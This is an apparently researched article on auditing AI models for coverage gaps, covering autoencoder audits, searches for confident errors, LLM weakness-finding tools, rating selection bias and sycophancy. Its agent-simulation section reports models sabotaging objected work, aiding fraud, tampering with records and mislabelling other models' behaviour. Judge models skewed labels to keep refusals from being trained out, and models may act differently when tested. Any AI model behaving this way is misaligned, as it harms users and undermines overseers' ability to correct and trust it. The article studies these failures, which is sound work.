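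The number of flagged concepts helps explain this. For Gemma, the method found more than 10,000 weak concepts outside AutoDetect's categories, from a dictionary of about 16,000. Another language model matched each category to several concepts, and a category could count as weak even if some of its concepts weren't. If 62% of all concepts are weak, each category has five, and one weak concept is enough to flag a category, then even random matching would flag 99% of the categories. The definition of "weak" is also unclear. The paper sets the cut-off at an accuracy close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with finding so many weak concepts in a model that answers plenty of benchmark questions correctly.

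Closer agreement between the two methods wouldn't have been conclusive either, because both rely on language models to interpret categories or judge answers and so could share the same mistakes. A stronger test would be to have people mark answers to new questions on the flagged concepts and to equally difficult questions on concepts the method rated as strong.

### From a weak spot to missing data

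Low accuracy on a concept can mean that the concept appears in hard questions. In the invented benchmark, the model scores 25% on refusal because it answered question C incorrectly, but the arithmetic may have caused the error. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It also weakens the finding that time-related concepts were among the worst for both Llama and Qwen, because the two models answered the same benchmarks.

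They ran one experiment to test a weak spot directly. "Foreign languages, names" had a low score for Qwen3-4B, so they wrote a logic problem and ran it ten times with two unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without the names and three times with them. This is suggestive, but if the names had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. They also used only one problem and didn't test a version with English names, so adding any names could have caused the drop.

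Even a confirmed weak spot can have causes other than a coverage gap. The model might have seen plenty of foreign names in training and learned a bad association with them, or later training stages might have damaged an ability it once had. The 314 missing concepts are even weaker evidence of gaps in the training data. They are missing from the benchmarks, but the model has features for them, so it already represents them in some form. Pretraining therefore probably covered them, though a later stage might not have.

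The method gets closer to training data when a developer has the dataset for at least one stage. The developer can run that dataset through the model and list the features that never become active. *Less is Enough* (2026) does this by comparison with a reference dataset for the task:

missing features = (task features active in the reference data) − (task features active in the new data)

This is the same idea as the set difference in combinatorial testing, with learned features in place of hand-chosen attributes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies a similar measure to safety data. New examples written for specific missing features brought coverage of the target list to 99.74%, well above the coverage from random safety examples with the same budget. However, the same features were used to write the examples and to measure coverage, so this figure shows only that the examples activated the features.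 Any effect on the model's behaviour needs a separate test.

### Concepts the autoencoder never learned

An autoencoder has its own training data, and it can miss rare concepts for the same reason that a language model can. Korznikov and colleagues showed this using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common feature was active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Leaving out the most common feature therefore adds roughly 20,000 times more error to the training objective than leaving out the rarest. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. Yet all four types accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, and someone who didn't know the true features could easily mistake this for success.

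Readable labels don't guarantee that the features are real either. The same researchers trained autoencoders on Gemma and Llama, but forced the autoencoders' directions to stay close to random starting values. Their labels scored 0.87 for fit, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and their features did about as well in tests that used them to edit the model's knowledge. Labels can also be too narrow. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) notes that labelling methods usually give each feature one explanation, although a feature may respond to several unrelated concepts. One of the worst concepts for Llama, which only handles text, was labelled "Image contrast adjustments". Bohacek and colleagues checked the passages behind it and found image metadata and Photoshop tutorials.

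Autoencoders also become less reliable on unfamiliar text, where an auditor needs them most. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the best possible set of features must satisfy. Real autoencoders meet these conditions on their own training data but increasingly fail to meet them as the test data becomes less similar to it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for image models, where existing features may detect only part of a concept that was missing from the autoencoder's training data.

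For example, if a model never learned what the Hausa idioms for self-harm that Onuoha and colleagues worried about mean, it has no feature for that meaning, and the autoencoder can't supply one. A message containing such an idiom would still activate other features, perhaps for Hausa in general or for the literal sense of the words. Competency Gaps would count the message towards those concepts, and self-harm in Hausa wouldn't appear on its list of missing concepts.

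## Searching for confident mistakes

An autoencoder can't list concepts it never learned, but an auditor can ignore the activations and check the model's answers against the truth. The main difficulty is finding out the right answers. An auditor can usually get only a limited number of judgements, from people or from another model, and has to decide which inputs to have judged.

Active learning sends people the inputs the model is least certain about, so it is a poor way to find confident mistakes, like the white dog that the classifier called a cat. These mistakes rank near the bottom of the list, and the budget usually runs out before people reach them.

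Checking inputs at random finds confident mistakes, but very slowly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a company that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of the pages with it and 95% of the pages without it. A random sample of 20,000 pages then includes about 20 with hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. Checking only the pages it passed as harmless would hardly help, because there would still be about 19,000 to check.

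### Paying people to beat a classifier

Attenberg and colleagues turned the search into a contest. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. The rules went through four versions:

1. Workers received one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. Other people decided what the pages really contained, which took minutes or hours, so players couldn't tell how well they were doing.
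2. The system began to show the classifier's verdict immediately. Players then found that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hate speech were the easiest to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.
3. The researchers split the contest in two, so that one task accepted only offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless.
4. They tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. A mistake made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned less.

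They ran the contest on two classifiers and compared it with checking a sample spread evenly across confidence levels. The hate speech classifier got 27% of the contest pages wrong, compared with 9% of the sample. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the contest errors, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most errors in the sample were close calls.

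The percentages aren't quite comparable. Players saw how the classifier labeled a page before they submitted it, so they could discard pages it got right, and finding a page takes more work than checking one. But the contest clearly found mistakes that the sample missed. A new classifier trained on some of the contest pages did well on the rest of them and badly on the errors from the sample, which suggests that the players had found consistent weaknesses rather than isolated errors.

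What a contest finds depends on what the players think to look for. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) proposed starting them off with simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions. The players then come up with examples that break the rules.

### Dividing the inputs into groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of what to check. Their method needs a pool of unlabelled inputs, the model's answer and confidence for each, and someone who can supply the true labels, but it doesn't need the training data. The auditor picks an answer for which mistakes are harmful, such as "cat", and keeps the inputs to which the model gives that answer with high confidence. In the experiments, the cut-off was 65% confidence, and the auditor could check a fifth of the remaining inputs.

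The algorithm first divides these inputs into groups. Each group is described by a few conditions on features, such as whether certain patches appear in an image. The algorithm favours groups whose members have similar features and similar confidence, and it keeps adding groups until every input belongs to one.

It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. A check pays 1 if it reveals a confident mistake and 0 if it doesn't, minus a charge for the label. After checking one input from each group, the algorithm always chooses the group with the highest score:

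score = average payout + √(2 × ln(total checks) / checks in this group)

The square root is a bonus for groups with few checks. Here is an invented example after 30 checks, ignoring the charge for labels.

| Group | Checks | Mistakes found | Average payout | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dogs | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| White cats | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Spotted dogs | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

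The next check goes to the spotted dogs. No mistakes have turned up there yet, but two checks are too few to rule the group out.

Each check also removes an input from its group, so old results gradually become less informative about the inputs that remain. The algorithm therefore weights each result by the number of inputs left in the group now divided by the number left at the time of the check. A result from when a group had 40 inputs counts half as much once only 20 remain.

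To test the method, the researchers created models with known gaps. They trained a classifier on images of black dogs and cats of other colours, then searched its confident "cat" answers. They also removed random subgroups from the training data for two sets of 10,000 sentences, one labelled by sentiment and the other by whether the sentence was subjective. In a fourth test, they trained a model on Amazon reviews of electronics and searched its answers on reviews of books.

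Grouping concentrated the mistakes. Their spread across groups, measured by entropy, was 32–37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. On the images, the full method did better than checking random inputs, the inputs with the least confident predictions, or the inputs farthest from the training data. It often checked white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often checked white cats, which were in the training data.

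The experiments suited the method, because it assumes that mistakes cluster, and removing a whole subgroup from the training data tends to produce a cluster. On the Amazon reviews, where the researchers hadn't removed anything, an existing bandit algorithm did slightly better than theirs at choosing among the groups. The method also can't find mistakes on inputs outside its pool, so if the pool contains no white dogs, the search will miss the model's mistakes on them regardless of the budget.

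### Finding the same blind spot again

Every confident mistake counts equally in this scheme. Bansal and Weld (2018) object in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that a near-copy of a known mistake then counts as much as the first sign of a new blind spot. Five mistakes from one part of a blind spot count as much as five that show its full extent, and a mistake on a very rare input counts as much as one on a common one.

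A search that maximizes reward also tends to keep finding similar mistakes, because another mistake is easiest to find near the last one. When Bansal and Weld ran the best possible bandit policy on a cat-and-dog classifier, the first five mistakes it found were mostly images of mackerel tabbies near a cage.

They proposed to score a search by how much of the pool its discoveries help to explain:

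utility = Σ confidence(x) × similarity(x, nearest mistake found)

The sum runs over every input x in the pool. Suppose the pool has six white dogs and four brown ones, and the model calls them all cats with 90% confidence. Dogs of the same colour have a similarity of 0.9, and dogs of different colours 0.1. If the search has already found one white dog, a second adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.09, to the sum. A brown dog adds 0.9 × (0.9 + 3 × 0.8), or 2.97, because the other three brown dogs are much more similar to it than to the white dog. The bandit would have counted 1 for either.

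Bansal and Weld's algorithm estimates the chance that each unchecked input is a mistake, multiplies it by the utility that the mistake would add, and checks the input with the highest result. The estimates start from the model's confidence, and each check updates the estimates for similar inputs. They compared the algorithm with the bandit and with an ideal search that chooses inputs step by step in the same way but has the locations of all the mistakes in advance.

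| Dataset | Gain in utility over the bandit | Share of the ideal search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 43% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld's algorithm averages 60.9% of the ideal search's utility. They call the ideal search an upper bound, but it isn't strictly one, because it chooses the best next step each time, which may not produce the best overall set. It always gets at least 63% of the highest possible utility, so in the worst case their algorithm would average only about 38% of that maximum.

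The gain over the bandit also comes partly from the new measure, since the bandit had a different objective. By that measure, the bandit did worse than simply checking the least confident inputs. The results confirm that rewarding variety produces more variety, but Bansal and Weld didn't test whether people who saw the more varied mistakes understood the classifier better. They also measured similarity between photographs by comparing raw pixels, which can be similar just because the backgrounds are.

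In 2021, Han, Dong and Demartini compared both searches with their own method in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*. They trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then added aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks to the test images. The classifier labelled one aeroplane a bird with 99.9% confidence. For a given image, their method lists the most similar images twice, first using captions written by people and then using the model's features. If the two lists differ, the model's answer is suspect.

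This search found more confident mistakes than either earlier search. But with up to 500 images selected, the coverage-based search improved the retrained classifier more, because its images represented the missing classes more evenly. The comparison also leaves out a lot of work, since Han and colleagues count only the selected images, though their method needs captions for every test image. A caption that mentions an aeroplane already shows that "bird" is wrong.

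### Searching language models

A language model accepts any text, so no fixed pool can include every kind of request. A search has to generate questions or take them from a benchmark. Most searches look for wrong answers without checking the model's confidence, although a fluent wrong answer gives a reader little warning whether or not the model was confident.

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool that Bohacek and colleagues later used to check Competency Gaps. It gives language models three roles. An examiner breaks a task such as mathematics into topics. A questioner writes five questions on each topic, then writes new ones based on those the target model answered worst. An assessor reads the failures and suggests weaknesses for the examiner to add to the list of topics.

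The target models, from 2023 and 2024, failed between 21.5% (Llama 3 70B) and 69% (Llama 2 7B) of the questions. Some of the questions they failed were surprisingly easy. For example, models that scored over 90% on a benchmark of mathematical word problems made mistakes when working out angles.

Some of the recorded failures may not be real, because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and marked the responses. People who reviewed 150 examples disagreed with 11.3% of the marks. Claude 3 Sonnet failed 31% of its questions. If 11.3% of its marks were wrong, and every error marked a correct answer as a failure, more than a third of its recorded failures would be false. Cheng and colleagues also found that repeated runs had similar failure rates but revealed different problems, which suggests that a single run finds only some of a model's weaknesses.

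A high failure rate can also come from repetition, as Bansal and Weld warned. On tests of following instructions, a rival method called OPRO made Llama 2 7B fail 72.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for AutoDetect, but its questions were much more alike. Training the model on AutoDetect's questions raised its score on a separate benchmark from 32.3 to 42.5, while OPRO's raised it only to 34.8. (Coding was an exception to part of this pattern, because there OPRO's questions were the more varied.)

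*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reuses the questions in an existing benchmark. A language model briefly describes the skill each question tests, and an algorithm sorts the descriptions into a tree, with broad skills at the top and single questions at the bottom. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini was right 75.1% of the time when counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of the time when applying trigonometry to geometry.

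The method uses a statistical test to check whether the model's true accuracy at each point in the tree is below a chosen level, such as 60%. A model that is right exactly 60% of the time would get 20 or fewer right out of 50 about 0.3% of the time, so that result is good evidence of a weakness. It would get four or fewer right out of ten about 17% of the time, so the same 40% accuracy on ten questions is only weak evidence. The method reports a skill only if its larger sub-skills are also weak, because otherwise it might list "algebra" when the model is weak only at abstract algebra. It doesn't correct for running many tests, so some of the reported weaknesses may be due to chance.

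### Newer automated searches

Searches from 2025 and 2026 use their budgets more carefully, but their designers still have to choose between following up a known weakness and looking elsewhere. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) presents a method that searches for factual errors by repeatedly retrieving material similar to what the model has already got wrong. It found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier tool, at about a ninth of the cost per error. However, an error count doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the errors represent.

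*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly divides the search budget between two branches. One writes questions on topics unlike those already covered, and the other makes small changes to questions the model got wrong. A score much like the bandit's, combining a branch's failure rate with a bonus if it has been tried few times, determines which branch to extend. For Grok 4.1 Fast, 34% of the effort went to new topics when the search started from one benchmark and 69% when it started from another.

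The researchers also define what a search ought to maximise:

value = Σ min(failures in a group, cap)

If at most ten failures of each kind count, 100 failures of one kind score 10, while ten failures of each of ten kinds score 100. Huang and colleagues found this score too hard to maximise directly and used it only as a guide. Afterwards, an algorithm groups the failures by kind of error as well as topic. For each group, a language model reads typical failures, along with borderline ones paired with similar questions that the target answered correctly, and then writes a description. The pairs help keep the description from being too broad.

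The search uses only questions whose answers a program or a web search can verify, which removes many false failures. This restriction also excludes much of what an agent does, because a program can rarely look up whether an agent should have sent a particular email.

### Simulated jobs for agents

For agents, researchers have searched through whole scenarios instead of single questions. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) described jobs in which an agent's misbehaviour could plausibly do harm. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, then simulated each job, with an auditing model playing the people around the agent. The researchers read the transcripts themselves and kept adjusting the scenarios. Earlier work of this kind had exposed misbehaviour in Claude 4 models that later retraining greatly reduced.

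They describe four types of failure: sabotaging work the agent objected to, helping a user commit fraud, giving another model's behaviour a false label, and coaching an employee to disclose confidential information. All four happened in simulations, not in real use.

Once a scenario had produced a clear failure, the researchers measured how often similar behaviour occurred. For three of the four failure types, they ran a fixed scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models, and GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts by outcome. Failure rates estimated from 20 runs are imprecise. The researchers' 95% interval is 0% to about 16% for a model with no failures, and 43% to 82% for a model with 13.

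Lynch and colleagues warn that the rates also depend on which models they used to develop each scenario, a problem they call adverse selection. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini interfered with the work without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and Opus did so in eight. A model with a lower rate might be safer, or it might fail just as often in a scenario tailored to it. The models used to develop a scenario don't always have the highest rates, though. The fraud scenario was developed largely against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, yet Opus 4.5 tampered with company records in only two of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20.

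Small changes to a scenario can also affect the results. Opus 4.5 never sent confidential information outside the company in the final version of the disclosure scenario, but it sometimes did in earlier versions, where a human colleague played a more active part. The count of zero for the final version also excludes the coaching that made the case worth reporting, because the researchers couldn't reliably detect it automatically.

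None of this shows that the failures come from coverage gaps. In the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the user, sometimes refused, and sometimes warned the victims without permission. It could recognise the fraud in some runs, so it doesn't simply lack the concept, though its training may have included few examples of what an agent should do next. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a simulation as a test.

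### Judges with the same weaknesses

All of these searches need a judge to decide what counts as a mistake. If the judge is a model with the same coverage gap as the target, it may accept the mistakes the search is meant to find. For example, if neither model can recognize the Hausa idioms for self-harm, the judge won't notice that the target missed one. Cheng and colleagues expect their method to work less well on targets as capable as its agents, partly because models tend to overrate their own answers. A judge from another developer may not help with gaps that both models have from training on similar web text.

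A judge can also give the wrong label despite knowing the right one. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. In one version of the prompt, the judges read that developers would use "no" answers to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that "yes" answers would strengthen such refusals in future models, the figures fell to 16.7% and 3.3%.

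In the original version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. These rates aren't a general ranking of the judges, because the transcripts concerned AI welfare and mass surveillance, which the researchers chose as subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, usually because it declined to give one.

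The results are also relevant to the failure rates for agents, because GPT-5.5 judged every model in those tests, including itself, and the published intervals cover only variation between runs, not the judge's mistakes.

Human judges can also mislead a search. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to votes from Chatbot Arena and found a group of prompts on which two small models ranked well above GPT-4. The group included many toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer the models that complied, so GPT-4's apparent weakness came from the voters' preferences.

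### When a search finds nothing

A random sample can set an upper limit on how often a model fails. If people check 300 inputs drawn at random from real use and find no mistakes, the overall error rate is probably below 1%, since a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. A search that chooses its inputs gives no such limit, because nobody knows how those inputs relate to real use. For the same reason, the failures it finds don't show how often the model fails. The contest players' 27% was not the hate speech classifier's error rate, and *CART* (2026), which tests language models with prompts that adapt to earlier results, cautions that the share of tests spent on a weakness doesn't estimate how common it is.

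Even the random sample can miss a rare domain. If a domain makes up 0.1% of use, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 inputs come from it. An adaptive search has a better chance of finding it, but only if its generator can produce inputs from that domain. Fixed tests are even more limited. *CART* reports that the largest differences between adaptive prompts and the original wording appeared where models had almost never failed on the original.

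Researchers can measure how much a search misses only if they already know what there is to find. Zeng and colleagues point this out about their own method, so they invented test results for an imaginary model with ten weaknesses that they chose. Their method recovered these weaknesses better than two other methods in most comparisons. But all ten were in skills that the benchmark tests, so the result gives no information about skills the benchmark leaves out.

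The biased training sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues provide a more realistic check, because the models actually lack the data. A developer could do the same with a language model by leaving a domain out of its training and seeing whether searchers who haven't been told which domain it was can find it. Success would be good evidence that the search can find gaps of that kind, but the developer can only leave out domains that someone has thought of.

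## What feedback from users and raters leaves out

People bring a system requests that its developers never thought of, so their complaints can reveal gaps that audits and searches miss. But a complaint reaches the developer only if someone asks the question, rates the answer and notices what is wrong with it. A domain can drop out of the feedback at four points:

1. Nobody brings the domain to the system.
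2. People use the system for it but don't rate the answers.
3. People rate the answers but can't tell good ones from bad ones.
4. A reward model trained on the ratings scores answers in a domain where nobody gave any.

A developer looking at the ratings sees no complaints in any of these cases, just as if the system handled the domain well.

### Requests that never arrive

People in some occupations use AI systems far more than others. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) finds that computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of US jobs. Construction, transport and food preparation each make up a smaller share of its use than of US jobs. Part of the difference is expected, because much of the work in those fields is physical. But builders also have questions about contracts, regulations and injuries, and those questions will be scarce in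 usage logs that include few builders.

People may also stay away because they expect bad answers. Managers hold 7% of US jobs and were 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI lacks judgment and management skills. If they are right, the system is weak at management but gets few complaints about it, because the people who could complain rarely use it for that work.

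Differences between countries are larger still. In the index's earlier September 2025 edition, Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population and Nigeria 0.2 times as much, a 23-fold difference per person. Countries with low use also used Claude less variedly, and a larger share of their use was for coding. A log of Claude's conversations therefore probably contains very little about everyday life in Nigeria, where many of the world's Hausa speakers live.

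People's requests also change over time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of traffic on Claude.ai in late 2025 but 19% three months later. As use spreads to new tasks, old usage logs become a worse guide to what the system has to handle.

### Requests that nobody rates

Most answers get no rating. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers had 36,000 turns of conversation with it and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. At that rate, a topic with 500 requests a month would get about three ratings, and a topic with 100 requests would have a 55% chance of getting none.

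Nam and colleagues looked for more feedback in the developers' follow-up messages. A language model classified the tone of each one and found 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, about 13 times as many signals as the rating buttons gave. Its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. However, this method leaves out the third of conversations in which the developer wrote only once, some because they got what they wanted and others because they gave up.

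Satisfied and dissatisfied people usually aren't equally likely to respond, so a low response rate can bias the results as well as make them noisier. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied people often end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also finds that positive feedback is rare and that negative feedback is common later in conversations. Some dissatisfied people don't respond either. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), one participant reported sometimes giving no feedback, and others started over instead of correcting the chatbot.

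The balance between positive and negative feedback varies between products. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that comments on research papers, whose users voted up 1.5% of comments and voted down 1.0%. These figures don't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to vote, because that depends on how many of the comments were good. If half were good, satisfied users were more likely to vote. If 80% were good, dissatisfied users were almost three times as likely to vote, because only 20% of the comments were bad enough to vote down.

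### Correcting for who rates

When satisfaction affects whether people leave a rating, the ratings are missing not at random. Response rates can also differ between topics, which is easier to correct.

| Topic | Requests | Ratings | Good ratings | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 9,000 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Law | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 40% |

The raw average is 121 good ratings out of 190, or 64%. But people rated 10% of the legal answers and only 1% of the coding answers, so law supplies more than half of the ratings and a tenth of the requests. Weighting each topic by its requests gives

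0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

This is correct only if the people who rated were typical of everyone who asked about the same topic. Suppose instead that dissatisfied people are κ times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. Then, within each topic,

(good answers / bad answers) = κ × (good ratings / bad ratings)

If κ is 3, the true shares of good answers are 96% for coding and 67% for law, and the overall figure is 93%. If κ is ½, the overall figure is 76%. The ratings in the table fit all three overall figures equally well. Each topic provides two counts, the number of ratings and the number of good ones, but there are three unknowns: the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied people. More ratings of the same kind would make the counts more precise but wouldn't show which figure is right.

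Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, fill the hole with outside knowledge about how people respond. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the requests into topics automatically, by similarity of meaning.
2. Count the requests, ratings and good ratings in each topic.
3. Estimate the three unknowns for each topic with a Bayesian model, which combines the counts with rough prior expectations. By default, the model expects satisfied people to rate about 7% of answers and dissatisfied people to be about 2.5 times as likely to respond. It has no strong expectation about quality. Topics with few ratings borrow information from the others.
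4. Average the topics, weighting each by its number of requests.

Nobody can check the result on a live system, because the true quality of its responses is unknown. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every response from one to ten. They counted a score of seven or more as good, and 62.5% of the responses met that threshold. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the responses. Satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of responses, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave a rating, by a ratio that also varied by topic, up to a chosen maximum.

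The table gives the error in the estimate of overall quality, in percentage points.

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Raw average | Weighted by topic only | With outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points, compared with 4 to 13 after correction. In the detailed results, the raw average's error was as low as 2.5 points when users' satisfaction had no effect on whether they responded. The full correction made the estimate worse in that case, but helped a great deal when dissatisfied users responded more often. At the 10:1 setting, versions of the Bayesian model without the outside knowledge were off by 22 to 33 points.

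The corrected estimates are also imprecise. In 50 repeated simulations at 10:1, the method's 95% interval always contained the true quality, but it was typically 40 points wide. In the main run, the interval ran from 38% to 72%, so the system could be poor or fairly good. Weighting by topic alone gave intervals about six points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true quality.

The simulation suited the method because satisfied users' average response rate was 7%, exactly the model's default. Google's developers rated only 0.6% of turns, so a company with a rate that low would have to change the default. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting new values from the company's own dashboard, using a shortcut that assumes about half of all answers are good. The shortcut sets κ to the number of bad ratings divided by the number of good ones. If that κ is used in the formula above for all the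 ratings together, good and bad answers come out equally common whatever the ratings were, so the result only repeats the assumption. The full model's estimate can move away from 50%, because its starting values are only loosely fixed and topics differ. But the true share of good answers in the test was 62.5%, too close to 50% to show how strongly the shortcut pulls the estimate toward 50%.

A developer can avoid the assumption by having experts check some answers chosen at random. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using a small set like this to test the method. In the example, if the true shares were 90% and 40%, checking 100 coding answers and 100 legal ones would let the developer estimate the overall figure to within about five points without knowing who tends to respond.

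### A topic with no ratings

Now add 2,000 medical requests to the example, with no ratings, and suppose that only 20% of the answers are good. When a topic has too few ratings to support its own estimate, the model falls back towards the average of the other topics. With coding at 90% and law at 40%, that would be roughly 65%. The overall estimate becomes

(9,000 × 90% + 1,000 × 40% + 2,000 × 65%) / 12,000 = 82%

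The true figure is 74%, so the overall number is only modestly wrong. But on a list of topics, medicine now appears to be in better shape than law, when it is actually much worse. The coverage coefficient for medicine would be infinite, but the method produces an ordinary-looking percentage. The version with outside knowledge might make that percentage even higher, because a model built on the assumption that dissatisfied people respond more often counts silence as a sign of satisfaction.

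The uncertainty around the 65% would be very large, which should warn anyone who looks at it. But Morandi and Viswanathan propose an automatic alert for a topic only when its estimated quality is below 70% and its 95% interval is narrower than ten points. A topic with no ratings could never set off that alert. Even law wouldn't, since 40 good ratings out of 100 give an interval about 19 points wide, and narrowing it to ten would take roughly 370 ratings. The thresholds are only illustrative, but any rule that requires a narrow interval will miss the topics with the least feedback.

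Rare topics can disappear even earlier, when the method sorts the requests. In the UltraFeedback test, the sorting step found 18 topics and labelled 49% of the responses as noise because too few similar prompts surrounded them. Morandi and Viswanathan excluded these responses from the analysis, reasoning that such small groups can't support an estimate. That is sensible for estimating an average, but an auditor looking for coverage gaps would want to start with the excluded responses.

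### Ratings from people who can't judge the answer

A person who asks for legal advice usually can't tell whether it is right. Nam and colleagues point out that even professional programmers may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for signs that they could lead users to false beliefs, value judgments that weren't really their own, or actions they might regret. In some, Claude had confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it had written messages to a partner for the user to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations.

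The conversations with moderate or severe signs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those where the transcript showed that the user had adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. People seem to penalise the harm they notice, but these ratings are low partly because the researchers often identified such cases from users' expressions of regret. The results don't show that people preferred the harmful part, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

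OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The programmer Simon Willison relays a Reddit user's report that the model said a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and advised investing $30,000 in it.

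The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment and also lists better use of memory and fresher data among the changes, so the ratings may be only part of the cause. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, it said it had focused "too much on short-term feedback".

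Before OpenAI released the model, the results looked good in both automated tests and A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their responses with everyone else's. But the A/B tests included thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it. The company began a full rollback on 28 April.

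The tests also had a coverage gap. OpenAI writes that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the ratings favoured sycophancy. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and allowed concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release.

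### Looking at conversations instead of ratings

A developer can look for sycophancy without relying on users' opinions of the answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users who asked what to do in their own lives left about 38,000 conversations. A language model then judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

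Sycophancy appeared in 9% of the conversations studied, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average across all topics would have hidden these higher rates. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. In others, it helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic chose to work on relationships because conversations about them included the most sycophantic cases. Overall, 9% of guidance conversations were sycophantic. Relationship conversations made up 12% of guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Conversations about spirituality were sycophantic more often, but they would have had to make up about 8% of guidance conversations to produce as many cases.

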